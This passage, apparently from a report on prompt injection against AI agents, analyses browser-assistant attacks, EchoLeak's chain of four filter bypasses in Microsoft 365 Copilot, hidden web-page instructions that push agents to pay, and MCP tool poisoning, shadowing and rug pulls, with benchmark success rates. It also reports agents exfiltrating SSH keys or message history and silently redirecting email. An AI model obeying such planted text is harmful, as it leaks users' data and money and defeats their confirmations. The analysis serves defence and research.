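Knowing who wrote a prompt would not establish whether the user wants it followed either. The traveller may paste in a colleague's instructions for booking conference travel and want her assistant to follow them exactly. In the forged-click attack, Anthropic wrote the prompt and there was nothing wrong with the text, but the user had not decided to run it. The developer's rules still take priority over a tampered prompt, so a standing instruction to ask before spending money may limit the damage if the model follows it and the question reaches the real user.

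Some of these flaws are easier to fix than prompt injection in general. The forged click worked with whichever Claude model the user had selected, because the fault was in the extension's code, and Manifold proposed a one-line check that rejects clicks made by scripts. Varonis recommends that vendors treat prefilled prompts as untrusted throughout the task, not just at the first step. A harness can do this because it can detect that the text came from a link. It could show the full prompt and wait for the user to accept it, though this would be less convenient. Pasted text is harder to handle, because a harness may be able to detect that the user pasted something, but not whether she copied it from a stranger's website or from her own notes.

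### Vendor vulnerability or user error

The argument for user error is that someone has to click a link, paste a prompt, or install a bad extension and perhaps turn off approvals. A malicious extension can do great harm without any AI, and Weizman agrees that one able to read sensitive pages and act in the user's sessions is already a serious compromise. Security advice also relies heavily on users. Microsoft tells them to treat links to AI assistants as cautiously as executable downloads, and to read any copied prompt before using it. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) tells them to remember that Claude's extension was still in beta. That soon changed, and GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports its general release to paying customers in late August.

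Microsoft's response to the Copilot link attacks supports the opposite view. All three attacks needed the victim to click a link, yet Microsoft patched them, so it evidently did not think the click made them the victim's fault. TechRadar reports that SearchLeak received a CVE number (an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws) and the maximum severity rating of 10. CoSnitch also received a CVE number, with a rating of 8.8, according to UNU, the United Nations University.

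Vendors have been less consistent about extensions. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) covers Forever Security's tests of five browser products. The researchers report that the attack had the same effect on Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, giving control of the AI agent but no direct access to files or the camera. Microsoft assigned a CVE number, rated the flaw 4.2 and paid the researchers $5,000. The Opera and Claude findings have no CVE number, and the payments were $900 and $600. The agents may differ in what they can do once hijacked, which would justify some of the difference. But all three vendors paid a bounty, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the user alone was at fault.

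When Anthropic first previewed Claude for Chrome, it included permissions for individual sites and confirmations for risky actions. Willison (2025) praised Anthropic's openness about the dangers but did not think it reasonable to expect ordinary users to make good security decisions about such a tool. The Copilot cases support his objection. A careful user who read the whole Reprompt prompt could not have learned what data the attack would take, because the later instructions came from the attacker's server. With CoSnitch, the prompt ran before the user had any chance to read it.

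Responsibility therefore depends largely on what the product let the user see and decide. If software runs a stranger's prompt on loading, or accepts a script's click as a person's, the vendor controls the faulty step and can fix it. The vendor is less responsible when the traveller copies a trip-planning prompt from a forum, can see the full text, and presses Enter. Even then, she may not recognise the harmful line in a page of instructions, and a vendor that connects the assistant to her inbox and bank card can expect some users to miss it.

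## Attacks hidden in web pages, messages and API responses

The attacks on Copilot and Claude for Chrome required the attacker to get a prompt into the user's own channel. An attacker can avoid this step by writing text that the agent will fetch. This text arrives as retrieved content, $R_t$ in the threat model, and the user may only have to ask an ordinary question.

### From planted text to changed action

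Suppose someone posts a review of a Lisbon hotel that contains an instruction for AI assistants. The instruction has no effect until a traveller asks her assistant to compare hotels near her conference. The model then proposes a search, the harness fetches the page, and the review enters the context window along with the room prices. If the model follows the instruction, this changes its next tool call, and it might book the hotel the reviewer wanted.

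Once the review is online, the attacker has nothing more to do, because the agent carries out the rest of the attack. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that such attacks may be possible without any direct input from the user. For example, an assistant that sorts new mail on a schedule reads whatever arrives.

Planted text does harm only if it gets through every stage, so the chance of harm is a product:

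$$P(\text{harm}) = P(F)\cdot P(E \mid F)\cdot P(A \mid E)\cdot P(H \mid A)$$

Here $F$ means that an agent fetches the source, $E$ that the hostile text enters the context window, $A$ that the model acts on it, and $H$ that the action causes a loss. If any factor is close to zero, so is the product. Attackers can raise $P(F)$ by making a page rank well in searches. A spending limit lowers $P(H \mid A)$.

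The factor $P(E \mid F)$ depends on how the harness turns a page into text. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, published a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants, five of them hidden from human readers. The tools that extracted the page's text ignored its styling, so they kept white text on a white background. They dropped an HTML comment (a note in the page's code that browsers don't display) and the description attached to an image, so four of the six instructions reached the model. A person saw that the service cost £52. The model received the same price but also, further down, an instruction to tell the user the service was free. This was one person's test of one setup. An agent that reads a page's raw code would receive the comment too, and one that works from screenshots would miss most of what a person can't see.

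### Who can write to each source, and who looks

Retrieved content covers sources that differ a good deal in how easily a stranger can write to them. The table gives the usual arrangement.

| Source | Who can write to it | Whether a person usually looks |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The site's owner, and anyone who can post a comment or review there | Often nobody, if the agent searches on its own |
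| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Perhaps, though the assistant may read it first |
| Calendar entry | The user, colleagues, and often anyone who can send an invitation | At the title and time, less often at the description |
| Shared document | Everyone with editing rights, and the authors of anything they paste in | Yes, but seldom at every comment or hidden column |
| Code repository | Its maintainers, and outsiders whose changes they accept | At the main code, less carefully at settings files |
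| API response | The service's operator, and anyone whose text the service stores | Almost never, unless someone reads the logs |

Email lets an attacker target a specific employee, whereas text planted on a web page works only if a suitable agent visits the page. The email also stays in the mailbox, where later searches can find it. Google (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invites as carriers of indirect injection. Invitations can also be sent to a chosen person. In a controlled test described in Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), a single malicious invitation got Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to give up a user's saved passwords.

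Code repositories are unusual because some of their files are meant to instruct the agent. Coding agents such as Claude Code load certain files at the start of every session and treat the contents as authoritative, so an attacker who gets a change into one of them does not have to disguise an instruction as data. Check Point Research also found that a setting in a project's files could make Claude Code run an attacker's command as soon as it opened the project, before the developer had seen the file. This flaw was in the harness and did not require manipulating the model, so Anthropic could patch it as an ordinary software fault. The wider practice of trusting project files is harder to remove, and Check Point Research reports that self-spreading malware later planted itself in Claude Code and other coding tools.

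People are least likely to read API responses, because these pass from one program to another. A temperature reading has little room for an instruction, but a hotel server's reply may include room descriptions and guest comments in free text, so even an honest operator can pass on text written by someone else. A structured format does not make the contents trustworthy. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* suggests that some agents give structured fields more weight than ordinary page text, though it adds that this varies between agents.

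### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, reported an indirect attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files, chats and internal sites. They called the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that required the attacker only to send an employee an email. Although only employees could use Copilot, it read email from anyone. When the employee later asked a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with genuine company documents and followed the instructions in it. "Zero-click" means that the employee did not have to open the email or click anything in Copilot's answer. The employee did have to ask a question for which Copilot would retrieve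 the email. The researchers made retrieval more likely by writing a long email that covered many common workplace topics.

Microsoft had several protections in place, and the researchers found a gap in each of them:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. The email never mentioned AI and read like advice to the employee, so the classifier let it through.
- Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter did not recognise every way of writing a link or an image address.
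- The browser would load images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and so could pass data to the attacker's server.
- Copilot normally cited its sources. The email got it to leave that message out.

The attack sent the data out in the address of an image. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee didn't have to click anything. Earlier versions required the employee to click a link or accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site, but the researchers refined the attack until it needed neither. None of the four gaps would have been enough on its own. Two of them, in the link filter and the list of approved image addresses, were in conventional web software, so Microsoft could close them without solving prompt injection.

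The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context window, which according to Ravia included the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched from the company's systems, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. It could not copy a whole mailbox at once, but it instructed Copilot to leak the most sensitive item available. A leak is a breach of confidentiality, although Ravia describes the outcome as a complete compromise of "data integrity". Microsoft's assessment, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), rates the harm to confidentiality as high, to integrity as low and to availability as none. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology scored it 7.5 because it judged that the attack did not alter data or reach beyond the vulnerable component.

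Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May 2025, about four months after the report. According to Information Security Buzz, Microsoft applied the patch on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of the flaw on 11 June.

SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild. Ravia repeats Microsoft's assurance that no customers were affected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" three days after disclosure. These are not three independent findings. Microsoft runs the service and is best able to check its logs, but it also has the most to lose from reporting exploitation. A lack of customer complaints would be weak evidence, since the attack could keep its email out of Copilot's citations.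 Still, the available evidence points to a vulnerability that researchers demonstrated but nobody is known to have used in an attack.

Ravia argues that EchoLeak belongs to a new class of attack, the "LLM Scope Violation", in which untrusted text gets a model to draw on trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia also recommends a guardrail sold by Aim, whose researchers discovered EchoLeak. Willison sees less novelty in it and, in a blog post, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both can be right, because stealing data through a link was familiar, but doing so without a click was new for a product of this size. In *EchoLeak*, an academic case study from George Washington University, Reddy and Gujral treat the chain of bypasses as the main lesson. In a preprint of the study, they propose several layers of engineering defence, including isolating prompts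 from different sources.

The patch left other ways to get information out of Copilot. In October 2025 Microsoft disclosed another flaw that could leak information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, again with a score of 9.3. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists it as not exploited. A third flaw followed in March 2026. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) gives it a score of 7.1, and exploiting it required some action by the user. Microsoft describes this flaw in the same single sentence as EchoLeak, but the entries are too brief to establish that the attacks worked alike.

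### What observers have counted on the open web

Researchers found EchoLeak while looking for a weakness. To learn what attackers do, several groups have searched for injections that other people had already planted. Google's security researchers scanned large collections of web pages, as did *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a study Soheil Khodayari presented in September 2026. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat research group Unit 42, uses the company's own detection data. Zscaler examined two campaigns closely, and Check Point Research looked at inputs to AI systems rather than web pages.

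| Source | What it counted | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Pages in a public web archive that contained known injection phrases, sorted by purpose | Most social media, pages behind logins, and unfamiliar wording |
| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | Injections in 1.2 billion web addresses | Private mail and documents |
| Unit 42 | Injections in the company's web detections, sorted by apparent intent and hiding method | Whether they had worked on the agents they targeted |
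| Zscaler | Two campaigns, and how 26 models responded to the pages in a sandbox | What other people's agents had done on those pages |
| Check Point Research | The share of inputs that its AI security systems flagged, by length | Which channel the flagged text had come through |

Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Check Point sell products that detect these attacks. Google sells AI assistants and has a reason to reassure their users, although its post warns of growth in such attacks. A web scan could not have found an email like the one used in EchoLeak, because it would have been in a private mailbox. The figures therefore describe public web pages, which are the easiest source to monitor but may not be the most dangerous.

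Injections are rare on the web as a whole. Check Point Research reports that the study of 1.2 billion addresses found roughly 15,300 injections, or about one for every 78,000 addresses. Around 70 per cent were in parts of the page that visitors never see, such as headers, comments and metadata. For text in the visible part of a page, the researchers loaded the page in a browser, waited 30 seconds, and checked whether the words were too small, too faint or covered by something else. Text extractors like the one in Saxton's test would discard the comments before any model read them, so some of these injections are harmless to most agents.

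Many of these injections have no criminal purpose. Google's scan, published in April 2026, found pranks, instructions about how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business, and requests that AI systems stay away. It also found a small number of attempts to steal data, which were less sophisticated than the attacks researchers had published the year before. Some pages told agents to delete all the files on the user's machine, but Google thought this was unlikely to succeed. The most common aim in Unit 42's data was also trivial, with 28.6 per cent of injections trying to make the model produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe. Another 14.2 per cent tried to destroy data, and 9.5 per cent tried to get harmful content past an AI moderator. Unit 42 doesn't give the total number of pages, so readers can't convert these percentages into counts.

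Google concludes that attackers are experimenting, while Unit 42 writes that indirect injection is "being actively weaponized". Part of the disagreement arises because Unit 42 grades severity by what the injected text asks for, not by how likely an agent is to comply. For example, it rates a hidden line that tells an AI to delete its database as critical, though the attack would work only on an agent that has permission to delete a database and obeys a crude command from an untrusted website. About 85 per cent of the injections Unit 42 found relied on persuasion, such as a claim of authority, and few used technical disguises.

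Unit 42's most elaborate case, reported in December 2025, looks criminal. It was a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 injection attempts, hidden in different ways, that told AI systems to approve the advertisement. The apparent target was an automated reviewer that decides which adverts a platform will run. Unit 42 believes this was the first such attack found in real use, but knows of no confirmed case of one working against a deployed reviewer.

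Simple searches for injections overcount them badly. Most of Google's early matches were research papers, blog posts and security articles that quoted injections to explain them. Unit 42's article would probably have matched too, since it opens with a request that AI agents not follow the commands it discusses. Google therefore used a phrase search only to find candidates, then used its Gemini model to classify each passage by purpose, and finally reviewed the results manually. The later steps remove false positives but cannot recover attacks that the phrase search missed.

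### Whether the number is rising

Google repeated its scan on several snapshots of the archive and found 32 per cent more injections in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. Repeating one method over time is better evidence of a trend than comparing different companies' totals. But Google did not publish its November count, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or several thousand. The comparison also covers only three months, and the archive's two to three billion pages a month come mostly from static English-language sites. The figure measures how much malicious text people planted, not how often agents read or obeyed it.

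Check Point Research reports a much steeper rise, with detections of long malicious inputs increasing about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly one per cent of everything it observed in May. The rate for short inputs stayed roughly level. It attributes the difference to indirect injection. Attacks that people type tend to be short, whereas a hostile web page or document arrives with all its surrounding text.

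That inference is reasonable but indirect. Check Point Research notes that the inputs agents process were also growing over this period, as companies gave them more web pages, documents and tool results. A detector may flag more inputs by mistake when it processes many new kinds of long document, and an update to the detector could have a similar effect. The company cautiously calls the pattern "consistent with" indirect injection becoming an operational threat, but elsewhere in the report it states that such attacks have moved to "routine use", which the detection figures alone do not establish. The fivefold rise also cannot confirm Google's 32 per cent, because the first figure measures a share of inputs to AI systems, the second measures a number of web pages, and their periods do not overlap.

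### Pages that ask agents to pay

Zscaler's July 2026 post describes the clearest attempts to make money directly from agents. One site posed as the documentation for a Python library, a package of reusable code. The attacker filled it with search terms so that a developer's agent would find it while trying to fix an error. In text hidden from human visitors and repeated in the page's metadata, the attacker told the agent that buying a three-dollar licence key would fix the error. The agent could pay by card or in the cryptocurrency ether, and anyone who paid in ether received a fake key. The visible page offered human developers the same useless purchase. Zscaler also found ten code repositories from the same attacker, each linked to a similar site.

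To test the trick, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with no real money. Four of the 26 models tested made the payment, namely two versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test measures $P(A \mid E)$ for one agent and one attack, under conditions Zscaler chose to find the greatest possible exposure. A real harness with a purchase limit or a confirmation step might have stopped some of the four, although the low price could help the attacker. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, told SC Media that sums of one to five dollars may be a deliberate choice, small enough to avoid fraud alerts and fit within an agent's usual limits.

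The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It used hidden text to instruct models to treat the fake address as authoritative and rank it first. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when DeBank's real site was available for comparison. When the real site was unavailable, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page provided. At least for well-known services, a simple remedy is for the harness to supply the real address.

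Unit 42 had already found similar pages in March. Four of its twelve published cases were attempts to obtain payments: a subscription, a donation, a running-shoe purchase and a transfer of 5,000 dollars. The running-shoe site also appears in Zscaler's list, so adding the two reports' cases together would count some activity twice.

It is doubtful that any agent has lost its owner money on these pages. Zscaler found that the attacker's ether wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the site requested, and SC Media confirms that none matched the price on the page. Zscaler suspects that the attacker had used the wallet in earlier schemes. An agent could still have paid by card, which the wallet would not show. But Zscaler's claim of "measurable real-world impact" rests on its sandbox results, in which nobody lost money.

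The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, states that the campaigns resulted in "financial losses". Zscaler had documented real pages, a real attempt to collect money and models that would pay under test conditions, but no financial losses.

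## Attacks through tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol

A hostile web page can affect an agent only if the agent fetches it, whereas a tool descriptor is usually in the context window before the user asks for anything. Connecting an agent to an MCP server therefore lets the server's operator add text to the context, and that text stays there even if the agent never calls the server's tools. As long as the harness loads those tools, the first two factors of $P(\text{harm})$ from the previous section, $P(F)$ and $P(E \mid F)$, are close to one.

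### What the server sends, and who reads it

When the travel assistant connects to the hotel server, its client sends a `tools/list` request. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, the server returns each tool's name, description and parameter schema. It may also include a title and icons for display, and annotations about how the tool behaves.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, point out that the protocol doesn't restrict the length or content of a tool's description. They read the code of twelve popular frameworks, the libraries from which developers build harnesses, and found that all of them pass descriptions to the model without any check designed to catch poisoned text. Parameter descriptions are also free text, so an attacker can put poisoned text in either kind of description before any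 tool runs, and in the tool's responses afterwards.

The user normally sees much less than the model. A client might show the title "Hotel booking" and an icon while the model reads a page of text about when and how to use the tool. The specification recommends that clients make clear which tools the model can use, ask for confirmation, and show the inputs before sending them. These recommendations are optional, and a client could satisfy the first by listing the tools' names without their descriptions.

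### Instructions inside a description

The security company Invariant Labs named this weakness "tool poisoning" on 1 April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), by Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, describes a test on Cursor, a popular coding agent. The researchers' server offered a tool that added two numbers, and the tool's description also contained hidden instructions for the model. When the user asked for a sum, the model first read a settings file that can hold the credentials for other MCP servers. It also read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and sent everything to the researchers' server in an extra parameter. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a simplified tool name and hid most of the input, so the user appeared to be approving an addition.

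A malicious tool description can affect an agent that never calls the tool. *Jumping the line*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a server whose tool description changed how the model wrote commands for other tools. Claude Desktop was among the products that followed the description, and the altered commands opened the user's home directory to every account on the machine. Trail of Bits calls this "line jumping" because the attack takes effect before the security checks do. MCP's safety model assumes that a tool can do harm only when the agent calls it, that users consent to each call, and that servers cannot reach each other. In this attack, however, the model followed one server's instructions when it wrote commands for another server's tools.

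Trail of Bits doubts that human approval would catch such an attack. Some coding agents let users turn approval off. Users who leave it on often consult an assistant about things they do not know well, and a developer working in an unfamiliar language may not recognise a harmful addition to a plausible command.

Invariant Labs describes tool poisoning both as a critical vulnerability in MCP and as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection. The second term fits better, since the instructions arrive in material the agent reads while working. Unlike other material the agent reads, tool descriptions are supposed to contain instructions. If the hotel server's description includes an instruction to check availability before booking, the traveller wants the model to follow it. A harness therefore can't remove every imperative sentence without breaking legitimate tools.

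### A description that changes after approval

Some clients ask the user to approve a server's tools at installation. The server can return different tool descriptions in response to the next tools/list request, and a client that doesn't compare them with the approved ones will load them without asking the user again. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull" and compares it to a known problem with software packages, where an author uploads a harmless version and adds malicious code later.

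In June 2026, Microsoft's incident response team described how such a change could work inside a company (Microsoft, 2026). In its example, a finance department builds an agent with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents, to help analysts with suppliers' invoices. The agent can read the approved list of suppliers and the team's email, and it uses an outside company's MCP server to check bank details. The manager responsible approves this server, but nobody carries out a separate security review.

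Later, a developer pushes an update to the outside server. The tool's name and the summary shown to users stay the same, but the description now includes an instruction to collect recent unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to each check. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent gathers the invoices and sends them along with the bank details, and the server returns a normal-looking answer. In Microsoft's account, every step is within the agent's permissions because the tool is approved, the analyst is entitled to read the invoices, and the server is on the list of allowed destinations.

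Microsoft writes that the pattern reflects techniques seen in 2026 against "a growing range of enterprise agents". It names no affected organisation and gives no number of cases or losses, and the finance department is an illustration. The post is good evidence that Microsoft's responders take the attack seriously but weak evidence of how common it is. Microsoft also says that the attack exploits no vulnerability in Copilot, only the trust boundary that customers create when they connect outside tools. That is fair regarding the description, which Microsoft did not write. But the new text takes effect only where a changed description does not trigger a fresh approval, and Microsoft chooses the default settings, which it acknowledges may raise no alert.

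### One server's description and another server's tool

In Invariant Labs' second test, Cursor was connected to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious one that again offered the addition tool. This time, the addition tool's description contained a false rule about the email tool. When the user asked Cursor to send an email, Cursor sent it to the attacker instead of the recipient the user had named. Cursor did not mention the change in its visible replies. The researchers call this "shadowing". It works because the harness puts the descriptions from every server into one context window, where nothing prevents text about one tool from affecting the use of another.

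A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined shadowing with a change to the tool description after approval. In this attack, an agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a malicious server with a tool that supplied a fact of the day. The malicious server gave a harmless description when the user approved it and switched to a hostile one the second time it started. The agent then sent the user's message history to the attacker through WhatsApp. The agent never had to call the malicious tool, so isolating that server's code would not have helped. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, because the agent was an authorised participant in the conversation.

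The user still had to confirm the outgoing message. The dialog showed a phone number instead of a contact's name, and the visible part of the message looked like a short greeting. The stolen text was past the edge of the message box, where the user could see it only by scrolling sideways. Confirmation dialogs protect people only if they show the parts of an action that matter, and an attacker who writes the parameters can influence which parts are visible.

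The NSA includes this case among security issues "identified and/or exploited in the real world". The case counts as identified rather than exploited, because researchers demonstrated it on their own accounts.

### Two tools with the same name

The fourth weakness lies in tool names, and attackers can exploit it without persuasive text. Under the specification, a tool's name should be unique within its server, but two servers may each offer a tool called "search". If a harness identifies tools by name alone, it may run the wrong one. The NSA reports that some orchestrating software automatically looked names up in public registries or local modules, which let attackers load their own code under a trusted name.

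The specification recommends that clients distinguish tools that share a name, for example by adding a server identifier to each tool's name. It warns against using the name a server gives itself as the identifier, because two servers can give themselves the same name. The harness therefore has to assign the identifier, perhaps from the server address the user entered.

This is an ordinary software fault, and the harness can fix it without help from the model. Pydantic AI, which Shaikh and Montaruli tested, refuses to load two tools with the same name. Attacks of all kinds succeeded there in 16.6 per cent of tests, compared with 23 to 26 per cent in the nine frameworks in the main group. The developers hadn't designed the rule as a defence against poisoning, but it blocked some test attacks because they relied on duplicate names.

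### How often models comply

Invariant Labs and Trail of Bits showed that these attacks could work but did not measure how often they succeed. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) introduced the first large benchmark for tool poisoning, with 1,348 test cases based on 45 real MCP servers and their 353 genuine tools. The researchers wrote the cases with the help of language models and checked each by hand. Each case pairs an innocent user request with one poisoned tool. The researchers gave the model the poisoned description alongside the server's genuine ones and recorded which tool it tried to call and with what parameters.

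The cases follow three patterns:

- The poisoned tool imitates a common function, such as telling the time. When the user asks for that function, the model uses a legitimate tool to do something harmful instead. On average this succeeded 36.7 per cent of the time.
- The poisoned tool poses as a background process. The user never asks for it, but its description adds a harmful step to other work. This succeeded 26.7 per cent of the time.
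- The description changes a parameter of a legitimate call, such as the recipient of an email. This succeeded 46.7 per cent of the time, perhaps because the model was still doing broadly what the user had asked.

Across twenty model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5 per cent. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8 per cent, and Alibaba's Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off had the lowest, at 5.1 per cent. Models almost never refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the description. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of refusals to the attack's use of a trusted tool for an ordinary operation, such as reading a file, with no harmful content that models could recognise from their safety training.

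The benchmark defines a successful attack narrowly. If the model called the poisoned tool itself, Wang and colleagues counted the attack as a failure, because such a call is easier to notice. These calls made up 18.9 per cent of the failures, and some would have been dangerous in practice. On the other hand, nothing in the benchmark could stop a harmful call once the model had proposed it. The results therefore estimate $P(A \mid E)$, the chance that the model acts on text it has read, not the chance of a loss.

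Wang and colleagues also took instructions from an older benchmark, InjecAgent, which hides them in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, the success rate was 0.1 per cent, compared with 41.8 per cent for MCPTox's own cases. They suggest that a tool result stands out because it is the newest text in the context window, while a description is one of many. Invariant Labs guessed instead that models might give tool results less authority than descriptions, after trying to attack the WhatsApp agent through an incoming message, without a malicious server. That attack exposed the user's contacts only after the researchers rewrote the text to suit its new position. In both experiments, text written for one channel worked less well in the other, which is weak evidence about which channel is more dangerous.

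The newest models in MCPTox date from 2025. Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, published a newer study in November 2026 in which they also actually ran the tools. Each test agent had a legitimate server and a malicious one, and a separate server that the researchers controlled recorded any stolen data that reached it.

| | MCPTox | Shaikh and Montaruli |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 20 model settings, 1,348 cases | 18 models, 12 frameworks, 45 scenarios |
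| What counts as success | The model proposes the harmful call to a legitimate tool | A call to the attacker's tool, contact with the attacker's address, or receipt of a secret |
| Overall success rate | 36.5% | 22.9% |
| Lowest | 5.1% (Qwen3-14b, reasoning off) | 0.4% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Highest | 72.8% (o1-mini) | 49.7% (Amazon Nova Pro) |

The two overall rates are not evidence of a decline from 2025 to 2026, because the attacks, models and definitions all differ. The 22.9 per cent also includes outcomes of very different seriousness. In about two thirds of the successful attacks, the strongest evidence was that the agent had called the attacker's tool. In 12.1 per cent of the successful attacks, or just under 3 per cent of all tests, the recording server received a secret. The rest led to contact with the attacker's address but no confirmed theft.

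Nearly all the resistance came from the models. Results in the nine main frameworks differed by no more than chance would explain, so switching from one of these to another gives a developer no protection. Results differed greatly between models. Only 8 of 530 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes correctly identified the attack as prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway, so a harness can't treat a warning in the model's text as a sign that the model has stopped.

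Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often more vulnerable because they were better at following the attacker's instructions. The attack success rate against Qwen3-8b rose from 14.0 to 41.8 per cent when reasoning was turned on. Claude Fable 5's result suggests that developers can overcome this tendency. That result may not hold against an adaptive attacker, because the test scenarios extended published techniques and were not tailored to each model.

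### What a behaviour hint is worth

Since March 2025, MCP servers have been able to describe the risks of their tools with four yes-or-no annotations, which a client can use to decide how cautiously to treat a call. About a year later, the protocol's maintainers wrote a post explaining the annotations and the choices a client might base on them.

| Hint | What it claims when true | Value if the server omits it | What a client might do |
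|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not change anything | False | Skip confirmation if true |
| destructiveHint | Any change may delete or overwrite something | True | Warn the user if true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities | True | Check the output for untrusted content if true |

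By default, a tool without annotations counts as one that may make destructive changes, do more harm if called repeatedly, and bring in text from untrusted sources. Developers can therefore publish a server without filling in any hints, and many have, but clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

During review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a hint it knew it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title. As a compromise, the maintainers called every annotation a hint, required clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

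The defaults strengthen Hosmer's case because they describe the most dangerous kind of tool, so any other value makes a tool look safer. An untrusted server can therefore use hints only to weaken a client's safeguards, and a client that ignores the hints loses some convenience but no protection. For example, if the hotel server marks its booking tool as read-only, a client that trusts this hint might skip the confirmation and let the assistant book a non-refundable room.

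Hints are more useful when the server's operator is known. A company that runs its own servers can use hints to require confirmation for deletions but not for searches. It can also combine hints with other signals, for example by blocking tools that reach outside the company once the agent has read private data. The maintainers argue that the combination of tools in a session matters more than any single tool. An email search is harmless alone, but becomes risky in a session that also includes untrusted web pages and a way to send messages out. Hints on individual tools can't capture this risk, because the operator of one server doesn't know what else the user has connected.

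Five proposals for new annotations were open when the maintainers wrote. GitHub and OpenAI had worked together on one that would label trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps in their own use of MCP. Companies want a richer set of annotations, while developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxing. About 17 per cent of users have turned on GitHub's read-only mode, the closest feature in real use. The maintainers' main caution is that a hint cannot guarantee anything, and this would apply to any new label too. Someone who needs to be certain that a tool can't send data out has to block the connection.

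### Access control and approval

The NSA's May 2026 paper criticises MCP for leaving such decisions to whoever builds the software. The protocol did not define how to tie a session to an identity. Many implementations had no authentication, and those that had it often did not distinguish permission to read data from permission to change or delete it. MCP also lacked a way for client and server to exchange these role-based permissions at the start of a session. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers in which 40.55 per cent required no authentication.

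Broad permissions make a poisoned description more harmful. In the NSA's example, a user who connected GitHub's MCP server let its tools act on the user's behalf in both public and private code repositories. A compromised tool could then copy private material into a public repository. Limiting permission to one repository at a time would have reduced what the model could reach, though it would not have stopped the model from following hostile text.

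The NSA notes that, according to MCP's own documentation, the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. Many products ask for consent when a user links an account and again before an action, but some have no way to record these approvals. Even in products that do record them, a server the user has already approved can often gain new capabilities or access to new data without the user being asked again. The NSA observes that operators continually make small improvements in the background, so a change in behaviour may go unnoticed, malicious or not.

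For organisations that use MCP anyway, the NSA recommends reviewing server code, running servers locally where possible, and keeping an internal register of approved servers. It also advises caution about letting agents discover tools at run time unless something verifies where the tools came from. The paper finds similar gaps in logging and in protection against overload. The recommendations suit an organisation with a security team, but the traveller with a hotel server and an inbox has no one to audit the server's code.

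### What the July 2026 specification changed

Two months later, MCP's maintainers released the largest revision of the protocol since its launch. In *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, lead maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) present it mainly as a way to make servers more reliable and easier to run at scale. Three of the changes affect tool descriptions.

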